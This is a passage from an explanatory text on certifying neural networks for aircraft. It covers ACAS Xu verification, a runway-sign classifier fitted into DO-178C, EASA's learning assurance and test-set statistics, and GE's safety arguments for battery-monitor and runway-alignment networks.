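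The inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the two speeds. The output is an instruction to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. Every entry in the table is a test with a known answer, so engineers can run the network on all of them, list each disagreement and decide whether it matters.

For networks of this size, mathematical proof can sometimes cover the encounters that fall between the entries. For example, it can show that the windshear network always raises the alert if the headwind falls by 20 knots or more. A fall of that size makes a − b at least 2, so L is at least 2. Because b − a is negative, G is zero. The score is therefore at least 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the property holds for every such pair of wind speeds, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. With L's weight at 0, the same steps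 give a score of −1.5, so the proof fails and reveals the fault.

Researchers have used software to prove properties of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks. One is that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network does not advise an aircraft to continue on course when another is straight ahead and approaching. For each unit in the network, the software has to consider the case where the output is zero and the case where it is positive. It can rule out many combinations of these cases early, but the computation can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

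Proof gives stronger confidence than testing, and confidence that no one could get by reviewing the weights. However, it covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and an engineer still has to decide whether those are the ones that matter. Comparing the network with the table also doesn't check the table itself. If the table's designers underestimated how sharply other aircraft turn, a network that copied it perfectly would repeat their mistake. But this is a familiar kind of problem. The assumptions behind the table are written down, and specialists can debate them and test them in simulations. Engineers are still judging the same kind of assumptions as before, and only the step from table to network is new.

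### No table for what a camera sees

By contrast, nobody can list the right answer for every picture a vision system might receive, or write a formula that gives it. In two papers, Dmitriev and his co-authors described a system they designed to find airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It scales each picture to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about 10¹¹⁸³⁷⁰ possible pictures.

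The developers can write requirements in words. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel required the system to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision of at least 95 per cent. They say they chose the numbers arbitrarily, which is reasonable in a demonstration. The requirements refer to an FAA circular for the types of sign. A circular can specify a sign's colours and lettering, but not every way the sign might look to a camera, for example through a wet lens at dusk.

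A written definition can also omit something that seems obvious. The study defines the network's precision as the number of signs it correctly detects divided by the number of signs present. By that definition, a network that found every sign but also reported signs on blank walls would score 100 per cent. A careful reviewer can spot this gap and add a limit on false detections, but gaps in a collection of pictures are much harder to spot.

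In their follow-up paper, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues reason that datasets act as high-level requirements because they directly define the system's behaviour. They also wrote requirements for the data, which call for pictures from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. A software tool links each picture to the requirements it helps to meet and charts how well the dataset covers them.

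This restores a form of traceability, from written requirements to data, that reviewers can check, but they still have to notice mismatches and gaps for themselves. The data requirements cover distances from 10 to 16 metres, although the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. They include fog and snow, although the system's requirements specify clear visibility. The listed conditions can be combined in 1,296 ways (3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), but one of the two datasets, reused from the first paper, had only 500 pictures. The chart could show every condition as covered even if the dataset had no picture of a distant sign in fog at dusk.

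### Fitting a network into DO-178C

Despite these difficulties, Dmitriev and colleagues went through DO-178C objective by objective and proposed a way to satisfy all the objectives for level D without waiting for a new standard.

Their method depends on treating training as part of system design, before the software process begins. The programmers then receive the trained model as a finished set of low-level requirements. This has a precedent in a supplement to DO-178C, under which companies already generate code from designs made in modelling tools. The written requirements for the model serve as the high-level requirements, and testers check the finished program against them as usual.

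Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights or confirm that they are accurate and consistent. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that work practically impossible. Level D also requires no structural coverage.

The method's classification of weights is debatable. DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code, and weights seem to fit it. If they did, the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. The study rejects this as impossible for a large model and leaves the category out. The network is equally opaque under either label, so a certifier who accepts the argument is accepting that level D never demanded much knowledge of a program's inner workings, which is plainly true for conventional software.

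The consequences of an error by the sign system depend on how it is used. The same network could read signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them (level D), brake the aircraft if the crew ignores a warning (level C), or help to steer an aircraft with no pilot (level B or A). For the level D version, the developers made 500 pictures with a flight simulator, kept 30 per cent of them for testing, and collected about 50 real pictures from online videos. They had started with 100 simulated pictures and added more until the network reached the precision they wanted on the test pictures. Because they used the test results to help decide when to stop, the test pictures are a less independent check.

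A test set of 150 pictures is small as well. Even if a network handled all 150 correctly, it might still fail on up to 2 per cent of similar pictures, at 95 per cent confidence. That is probably good enough for a system that reads signs to an attentive pilot, but nowhere near good enough for one that steers.

Level C adds the objectives that a network cannot meet directly. Dmitriev and colleagues used an established technique in which two different components do the same job and a third compares their outputs. Each network then needs only level D assurance, while the system achieves level C. The table lists the main substitutions across the two levels.

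| What DO-178C asks for | Difficulty with a network | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed high-level requirements | Words do not fully define the task | Review the datasets as requirements too |
| Traceable, accurate low-level requirements, from level C upwards | People cannot interpret the weights | Build two different networks to level D, with a monitor |
| Full verification of any parameter data file | Impossible for a large model | Class the trained model as low-level requirements instead |
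| Structural coverage, from level C upwards | One test can achieve it | Add other checks for unintended behaviour |

The two networks have different structures, and different people developed them in different programming languages. One was trained on images made with the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane. The monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it share less than 32% of the total area they cover.

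That threshold is lenient. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, the result is one third, and the monitor accepts it. The developers chose 0.32 from test results to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. A stricter limit would catch more errors but also switch off the system more often. Someone has to judge that trade-off, because an availability figure alone does not show that the system is safe.

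The larger doubt is whether the two networks fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already called independence into question for separately written programs. Separate simulators reduce the risk of shared errors in the data, but both might leave out the same thing, such as faded paint or a sign half hidden by snow. A sign that is hard for one network is also likely to be hard for the other, and if both make the same mistake, the monitor detects no disagreement.

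European certifiers may not accept the reduction either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, which was writing its own objectives for machine learning, does not allow a lower assurance level just because a network is part of a larger system.

### The case for treating a frozen model as ordinary software

Many engineers think that this discussion makes networks sound stranger than they are. A frozen model is a fixed list of multiplications, additions and comparisons. If the code is deterministic and the model no longer learns, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) treats the model as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, determined by its weights. Delseny and colleagues had called machine learning "fundamentally stochastic", meaning that chance plays a part in it. That description fits training much better than it fits the installed product. Developers can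 store the weights, control every change to them and repeat any test exactly.

In 2025 a panel of specialists discussed this case at a forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The panelists were Kim Wasson of the air taxi developer Joby, Robert Voros of Merlin, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and Natasha Neogi of NASA. According to Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe*, they rejected the claims that all AI is non-deterministic, that no tools exist to monitor it in real time, and that certifying it would require a whole new set of assurance methods.

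The panel based much of its argument on existing system-level practice. Engineers can still assess the hazards of a function before they choose the technology for it. They already use requirements to handle misleading information, and the windshear system could give false alerts long before anyone proposed a neural network for it. The panel also pointed out that regulations require crews to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily how it works inside.

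All of this is correct and answers some of the objections, but it is less help to the person who has to approve the software. Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 that a deterministic program can still fail unpredictably. Determinism lets a tester repeat a result but gives no assurance about untried inputs. With readable code, a reviewer can often reason from one input to the next, because the same visible rule covers both. Even under the framework that describes a frozen model as a function, developers are expected to show that the model generalises beyond its training data and that small changes in the input do not cause sudden changes in the output.

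Wasson also told the forum that "systems are declared safe based on the ability to demonstrate processes". This is a fair description of how certification works, and McDermid and the National Research Council had questioned this reliance on process. It gives less assurance when steps such as structural coverage no longer do what their designers intended.

Later work has answered one part of the problem fairly well. Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the aircraft's own, which may round numbers differently. Even the order of additions matters, since a computer can get slightly different totals from (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to keep such differences within a limit. Suppose a network may be wrong by at most 5 metres, and its largest error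 on the test data is 4.2 metres. The installed version will then stay within the limit on those data if its outputs never differ from the original's by more than 0.8 metres:

error of installed version ≤ error of trained version + difference between the two

In trials on several industrial networks, Valot and colleagues found that installed versions could keep the properties of the originals, even with less precise arithmetic. Engineers can therefore check by measurement that the aircraft carries the network they tested. This check applies to the inputs in the dataset and does not show whether the original network was good enough.

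By 2025 the FAA and Collins Aerospace had agreed on a method for approving one level D network, so the panel had grounds to say that existing processes can accommodate some machine learning. But the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that safety-critical uses in general still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods.

The two positions are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Cofer told the same forum that unintended behaviour is the main way AI systems are unsafe, and that developers therefore need larger validation datasets. In slides from 2023, his company had asked how anyone could tell whether a dataset was complete and representative. Reviewers could look for unintended behaviour in hand-written code itself, but for a network they must judge whether the data include the situations in which that behaviour would appear.

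## 2020–2026: Europe's learning assurance and the judgements it leaves open

If data define what a network does, an authority needs rules about the data and about how well the network must perform on them. EASA started working towards such rules in July 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing neural-network flight control software and hoped to have it certified.

### From a joint study to a proposed rule

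The first study by EASA and Daedalean, published in March 2020, examined a network that uses camera images to help pilots land. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two studies together covered every step of a development process for such systems. EASA learned from engineers who had built such a system, but this also meant that a future applicant helped draft the ideas EASA would judge it by. Companies had also helped write DO-178, but in a committee alongside their competitors.

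The main result was learning assurance, which EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines as the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The machine learning constituent (the trained model with its data processing) must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and generalise sufficiently. Developers can state the level of performance as a number, but someone has to judge how much confidence is adequate and how much generalisation is sufficient.

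In EASA's draft guidance of April 2021, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge was "providing guarantees" that a network trained on samples would perform adequately on new data. By 2024 the challenge was to provide adequate confidence. This weaker goal is easier to defend, but it relies more on judgement and less on proof.

EASA groups applications by how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person, who takes every decision and action. At Level 2 it can also act by itself, while the person watches and can override it. At Level 3 it acts under remote supervision or none. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. EASA published a concept paper on Level 1 in December 2021 and added Level 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error)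 and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge). EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Concept papers are not rules, but EASA can apply them to a single project through a certification review item, which works much like an FAA issue paper. EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to produce general requirements, partly because the EU's AI Act calls for them. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and covers systems that assist people or work with them.

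Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had reported that EASA planned it for 2026, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work lasting until 2027. In late 2026, Europe therefore had detailed guidance and a draft rule, but no final rule.

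### Choosing the conditions and the data

Engineers often draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean added another V for machine learning, which makes a W. The team prepares data, trains a model and tests it in the first V, then installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and tests it again in the second.

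A network could be built to detect other aircraft in pictures from a forward-facing camera. The engineers would begin by defining its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. They might list the time of day, the weather, the sun's position, the height above the ground, and the distance and type of the other aircraft. They could then use this list to check whether a picture falls inside the domain.

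They have no way to measure whether the list is complete. If nobody thought of insects on the lens, no chart of the data will show that images with insects are missing. Engineers have always faced this problem when they list the ways a system could fail, and Boeing's engineers got it wrong with MCAS.

Next, the team collects pictures and labels them. It sets aside validation data for comparing candidate models, as well as training and test data. Under EASA's objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, the team must define requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, and verify that the data meet them. Some of this is easy to measure. For example, two people can label the same pictures separately, and their disagreements give some idea of how many labels are wrong. If 1 per cent are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to make mistakes on 1 per cent of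 the pictures.

It is harder to decide what mixture of pictures the data should contain. Suppose the network misses 0.5 per cent of aircraft in most conditions but 20 per cent when the sun is low and straight ahead, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If the test pictures have the same mixture as real flights, the measured miss rate is:

(0.99 × 0.5%) + (0.01 × 20%) ≈ 0.7%

The network would pass a 1 per cent limit on its miss rate, although a pilot relying on it while flying into a low sun would get no warning of one aircraft in five. If half the test pictures had a low sun, the weakness would be obvious, but the measured miss rate would be about 10 per cent, far too high an estimate for normal service. The team can solve this by reporting each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each one occurs. To do that, someone has to know those frequencies and must first have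 suspected that a low sun matters.

The team then chooses a type of network, a training method and a measure of success, and compares the candidates on the validation data. People must decide what the measure should count, because two networks with the same error rate may not be equally safe. Suppose the validation data contain equal numbers of pictures of five aircraft. One network might miss every fifth picture of each aircraft, while another detects four of the aircraft every time and never detects the fifth. Both miss 20 per cent of the pictures. The first may be usable, because other software can follow an aircraft from one picture to the next, but the second could lead to a collision with the aircraft it never detects.

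EASA wants developers to identify the software and hardware they use for training, and to qualify them if they want credit for a reliable training process. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to depend on this environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. That is sensible, since a good training process can still produce a bad network, but it also means that a lot depends on the test data.

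### How many test pictures are enough

EASA asks for quantified generalisation bounds in objective LM-04. Such a bound is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the difference between the network's true and measured error rates. The simplest kind comes from results on the test data.

Let p be the chance that the network is wrong about a picture taken at random from service conditions. The testers take n such pictures independently, and the network is wrong about a fraction p̂ of them. They want p̂ to be within ε of p, and will accept a small probability δ that it is not.

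Write X for the result on one picture, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The fraction p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when the sum of all the (X − p) is at least nε. For any positive number s, that is the same as e^(s × sum) being at least e^(snε). A positive quantity with average m has a probability of at most m ÷ c of reaching c. Therefore:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × [average of e^(s(X − p))]ⁿ

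The power of n appears because the average of a product equals the product of the averages when the pictures are independent. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved that the average in the brackets is never more than e^(s²/8), whatever p is. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−snε + ns²/8). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the two together give:

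P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives the number of pictures:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), n must be at least ln(40) ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400 pictures.

If the network makes no mistakes at all, the testers can say more. A network with error rate p gets n independent pictures right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still has a 5 per cent chance of doing so satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small p this gives:

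p ≈ ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 18,400 pictures without a mistake, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.016 per cent, or about 1 in 6,000. The table compares the two results.

| Error rate or margin | Pictures needed to measure the error rate to within this margin | Pictures needed, with no mistakes, to show that the error rate is below this |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | About 30 |
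| 1% | About 18,400 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 1.8 million | About 3,000 |
| 0.001% | About 18 billion | About 300,000 |

The first method needs many pictures because it has to work for any error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance affects the result most. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The second method needs far fewer, but it works only if the network has made no mistakes, and vision networks usually make some.

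Even an error rate of 1 in 6,000 is high for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, because at 36,000 pictures an hour it would allow about six mistakes an hour. If every mistake caused a major failure, the network would have to process about 300,000 hours of pictures without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it met the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The formula for failure-free hours gives the same figure, so counting pictures instead of hours does not reduce the testing needed.

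### When the arithmetic stops working

A camera like this takes 18,400 pictures in about half an hour, but they are not all independent tests, because if the network misses a distant aircraft in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next, a tenth of a second later.

Suppose the pictures come from 100 encounters with other aircraft, with 184 pictures of each. A common approximation for the number of independent pictures they are worth is:

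n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of pictures in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two pictures of the same encounter. If ρ is 0.5, the set is equivalent to only about 200 independent pictures. A perfect score would then show that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent, not 0.016 per cent. If the network always got either all or none of the pictures in an encounter right, the set would be equivalent to 100 independent pictures and the limit would be 3 per cent.

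The testers could estimate ρ from how mistakes cluster. If there were no mistakes, they have no data for that estimate, so the best test result gives them the least information about how strong the evidence is. The cautious choice is to count each encounter once. Even this may overstate the evidence if all 100 encounters took place near the same airfield in the same summer, and someone who knows the system has to judge whether that matters.

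Both results also depend on the test pictures coming from the same conditions as real flights. Suppose 2 per cent of the pictures in service show something that the test data left out, such as a new kind of drone. In the worst case the network is wrong about all of them. Its error rate in service could then be:

(0.98 × 0.016%) + (0.02 × 100%) ≈ 2%

That is more than a hundred times the limit the testers calculated. Collecting another million pictures under the old conditions would not help, because the calculation is only as reliable as the earlier judgements about the operational design domain and the data.

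There is a further problem if the team uses the same test data repeatedly. Testing 100 candidate networks and choosing the best gives chance 100 opportunities to flatter one of them. To allow for k candidates, the team can divide δ by k:

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With 100 candidates this comes to about 41,500 pictures, which is feasible. However, the formula applies only if the team settles on all the candidates before seeing any results. If the engineers study the mistakes and then build a new network to avoid them, nobody can say how many candidates they might have built. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test data will invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully.

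### Bounds from training data and the MLEAP project

By the same formula, good results on the training data guarantee little about performance on new pictures. Training uses that data to select one network from all those the weights could represent, so a guarantee has to cover every one of them. A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible versions. With k set to that number, the formula requires about 28 billion pictures for a margin of one percentage point.

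Mathematicians have found sharper bounds by taking into account that training is much more likely to produce some networks than others. These bounds can require far less data, but for large networks they are often still too loose to be useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet LM-04 with a mixture of extensive testing and theory, though given these figures, developers will have to rely mostly on testing.

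EASA managed an EU-funded research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Over two years, Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to show that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. When the final report came out, EASA (2024) said that the consortium had identified and assessed "some methods and tools" on complex aviation examples and had proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process. EASA did not announce a bound or a measure of representativeness that would be enough by itself.

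The project seems to have left much of the problem unsolved. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that practical ways to demonstrate the bounds were still under investigation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats how to achieve EASA's objectives as an open question, because EASA does not specify the tools and processes. Authorities often leave the choice of method to the applicant. But an applicant who has to meet the structural coverage objectives in DO-178C can buy a tool that calculates a percentage by a well-understood method, whether or not that percentage is useful.

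A measure of representativeness would not settle the matter. It compares one set of data with another, such as how often haze appears in the test pictures and in weather records for the same routes, but somebody has to choose the records and decide that haze is worth comparing. Combinations of conditions are a bigger problem. One dataset for the airport signs had 500 pictures for 1,296 combinations. Many of the missing combinations may be harmless or impossible, but someone who knows about flying has to say which.

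### From the trained model to the aircraft

The second V is closer to ordinary engineering. The team converts the trained model for the aircraft's computer and must show that the conversion has not made it worse. It can measure running time, memory use and the difference between the two versions' outputs, much as Valot and colleagues did. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that after any later change to the hardware or software platform, the team must analyse which objectives it has to meet again. People still have to decide how much measured difference to accept.

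Engineers can protect against some of the model's mistakes when they connect it to the rest of the system. Tracking software can keep following an aircraft when the model misses it in a few images. A monitor can look for inputs unlike those the model was developed for and warn the crew not to rely on the model. Cima and colleagues consider such checks essential because the model's performance figures don't apply to those inputs.

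A monitor needs testing too. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures. If 2 per cent of all pictures are unfamiliar, 0.1 per cent of all pictures will be unfamiliar ones that the monitor misses. That is a big improvement, but still about six times the 0.016 per cent that the original test suggested. The 95 per cent figure also comes from a test on the kinds of unfamiliar picture that somebody thought to include, so a monitor that recognises fog and snow may still miss the new drone.

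Before the system-level tests, the W-shaped process includes an independent check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. This check could catch test pictures that had leaked into the training data, or a range of distances missing from the data. It is less likely to catch a condition missing from the operational design domain if the checker works from the same list of conditions.

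EASA accepts that developers may be unable to explain everything a network does, but it wants them to open the "black box" as far as practicable and reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants people to keep all decision-making authority.

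Pilots have good reason to insist on this, since they have to cope when automation fails. Taken literally, though, their condition would rule out most vision networks, including ones that only help a pilot look for traffic. For networks that only assist the pilot, it seems more useful to ask whether the pilot will know when the network is no longer reliable.

### Why levels A and B are excluded

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said that it would initially not accept networks trained on labelled data if any part of the machine learning constituent was at level A or B. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. It said it set the first limit because there was little experience of using the guidance in operation and some methods for meeting the more difficult objectives at the highest levels did not exist yet. EASA told Halldale that the 2025 proposal also limits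 criticality at first and does not allow systems to keep learning in service.

This admission is frank and reasonable. EASA also warned that current technology might not meet some of its objectives. The committees that wrote DO-178 went ahead with level A despite a similar lack of measurements, but they could rely on reviewers who read the code. EASA declined to let expert opinion substitute for all the missing evidence, which suggests that it takes the limits of engineering judgement seriously.

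The line between levels B and C is a judgement, however, because no test shows that learning assurance is good enough for a major failure but inadequate for a hazardous one. The committee writing the joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has drawn the line in the same place, so there is at least broad agreement about it. The limit also protects people only if engineers have classified the failure correctly. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, and on that classification alone a neural network could have performed the function at level C.

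EASA says it will reconsider the restrictions as experience grows. For level C this could work well. Suppose 500 aircraft carry the same network and each flies 3,000 hours a year. By the 3 ÷ n rule, one year without a failure would show a rate of fewer than two failures per million hours, well within the limit for major failures. Reaching the limit for hazardous failures would take 20 years without a failure, and the limit for catastrophic ones 2,000 years. If the company retrained the network in the meantime, it would be hard to say how much of the earlier record still counted. EASA can learn a lot from service experience about what goes wrong with networks, but any decision to admit them at level A will still rest mainly on judgement.

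That experience has been slow to arrive. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that its framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The first candidates were a system that warns of runway overruns and then one that detects traffic (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). In September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first approvals by the end of that year. A year later, in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI: two concept papers, a rule proposal, the MLEAP project and a survey on ethics. It did not mention an approved system. EASA may have left out an approval, but it would have had good reason to include its first.

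## 2023–2026: Safety arguments and measured performance for neural networks

EASA's learning assurance leaves people to decide whether a dataset is complete and whether the evidence from it is enough. Researchers in the United States have tried to make such decisions easier to inspect or to reduce their number. FAA-funded engineers at GE wrote out the argument that connects evidence about a network to the safety of the aircraft. Ganesh Pai, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated how often a network may be wrong before the system misses its safety target.

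### Three properties in place of a list of objectives

GE's arguments use the Overarching Properties, which began at an invitation-only FAA workshop in December 2015. The participants wanted to reduce the existing objectives for systems, software and hardware to a small set that would suit any technology. Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that a certifier should be able to approve a product if it has all three properties.

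| Property | What the developer must show | How the windshear program could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely record what the stakeholders, the regulations and the safety assessment call for | The requirements give no response to one valid radar reading |
| Correctness | The product does what those requirements state, in all foreseeable operating conditions | The programmer misplaces the brackets |
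| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect | Leftover test code can switch off the alert |

A working group spent 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. A European research project found the criteria deficient in case studies, so the group turned to explicit arguments. Each applicant would have to supply the reasoning for its own product, even though the committee behind DO-178C had never agreed on the reasons for its objectives.

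Holloway explains the logic with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn confirms that a product has three properties, and those properties are sufficient for safety, a certifier can approve the product without knowing anything about its developers or their methods. Real certifiers need grounds for believing both that the product has the properties and that the properties are sufficient. Holloway treats their sufficiency as an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated, and says current practice cannot give certainty that a product has them, except perhaps for impractically simple products.

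Developers may also assume, without justification, that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. The properties do not cover safety assessment either. An argument that relied on Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS without checking it would have repeated the assessment's mistake about pilots.

### A battery monitor at level D

GE's team started with a function whose failure would have only minor effects. When an aircraft loses electrical power, a backup battery keeps the flight data recorder running for ten minutes. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which two small networks monitor this battery. One estimates the remaining charge, and the system recharges the battery when the estimate is 30 per cent or less. The other estimates how far the battery has aged, and the system signals that it needs replacing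 when its estimated capacity falls to 70 per cent of the original. A wrong estimate from either network could leave the recorder without power when the aircraft's electrical supply fails.

The team wrote 11 premises for the three properties, dropped two that it considered unnecessary at level D, and proposed evidence for the other nine.

| Property | Premise | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements address all the relevant constraints | A reviewer reads the requirements |
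| Intent | There is a way to verify the requirements | A reviewer reads the qualification plan |
| Intent | The design deals with abnormal inputs | A reviewer reads the requirements and design |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the operating conditions | A reviewer examines the data |
| Correctness | The constituent meets its requirements (two premises) | Test results |
| Correctness | The constituent handles abnormal inputs properly | Results of robustness tests |
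| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure mode that could do unacceptable harm | A reviewer examines the assessment |
| Innocuity | The requirements deal with all of those failure modes | A reviewer compares the two |

Six of the nine premises rest on a reviewer's opinion. GE modelled these reviews on existing standards, so they require no more judgement than usual. The argument lets a certifier see which claims depend on judgement.

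Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can identify which parts of a network correspond to no requirement. Paul and colleagues argued by contradiction that no part of the constituent can do unacceptable harm if the assessment has identified every harmful failure mode, the requirements address all of them, and the constituent meets the requirements. The argument is valid, but almost everything that was in doubt is in its premises. The team called this an "ad-hoc solution".

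Accounts differ on how well the battery arguments worked. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, report that GE established Innocuity for the network that estimates ageing but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because it was doubtful whether the data were representative. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which Innocuity holds only if the constituent is also correct. The GE team was more positive in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), writing that its level D arguments "sufficiently considered all safety risks", though only for a simple system whose failures would be minor.

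### A runway alignment system at level A

As a harder test, GE's team designed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. The team assumed the system would be level A, where EASA does not currently allow neural networks.

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera has its own perception subsystem, with a filter that blocks unusual pictures and a neural network that uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system calculates a correction from the three sets of estimates and sends it to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in one version and nobody can in the other, but GE considers that a failure could be catastrophic in both.

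GE used a network that other researchers had trained on pictures from a flight simulator. All the pictures show one runway, from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft. Processing reduces each picture to an 8-by-16 grid of brightness values, so the network receives only 128 numbers. Its developers used 179,327 pictures for training and 26,396 for testing. At one picture a second, the test set amounts to about seven hours on the runway.

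The developers also trained separate networks, each on pictures from a single condition. The table gives the average squared error for three of the five networks, with errors in distance and angle combined into one figure.

| Training pictures | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast skies | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
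| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

GE takes the last row as a sign that the network generalises across conditions, but that network had trained on night pictures, and its error at night was still four to six times its error in the other conditions. The morning network is a better guide to what happens when developers leave a condition out of training. Its error at night was about 45 times its error in the morning.

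An average squared error also does not show how the errors are distributed, which is what a certifier most needs to know. Suppose that all the error at night is in distance, measured in metres. An average of about 16 could mean that the network is always 4 metres off, or that it is exactly right 99 times in 100 and 40 metres off the other time. GE's example requirement for the subsystem is to compute the angle to the centreline, but it gives no tolerance, so it does not help to choose between these cases.

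### Hazards and arguments for the runway system

GE's hazard assessment has three levels. At the first, the whole system could lose steering or steer wrongly. At the second, the perception subsystems could cause these failures by supplying no data or misleading data. At the third, inside a subsystem, the network could give a wrong output for a slightly distorted image, or the filter could block an image unlike the training data, leaving the network without input.

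A stricter filter stops more misleading estimates but makes it more likely that all three subsystems will give no estimate at the same time. GE classes both kinds of failure as catastrophic. It does not settle how to define an unusual picture.

To satisfy Intent, developers must show that the requirements and the training data match what stakeholders want. GE treats the training data as equivalent to low-level requirements, so it wrote a requirement that the data include all "known" variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Limiting the requirement to known variations makes it achievable, but also lets developers comply without covering a variation that nobody thought of.

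For Correctness, developers must show that the constituent meets its requirements. They test both the trained model and the installed version on qualification data that the model's developers have not used. GE also had to account for how pictures are processed before they reach the network, because the test results would no longer apply if the aircraft's cameras reduced pictures differently from the training software. Identical processing at every stage is an assumption of the new argument, and engineers must verify it separately.

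The Innocuity argument changed most. A network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary picture it has not seen before, and nothing inside its subsystem can detect the mistake. GE regards this as acceptable behaviour for a network but now counts it as a failure condition if it could lead to harm. Another part of the aircraft may handle the failure. In the example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three subsystems disagree for ten cycles in a row.

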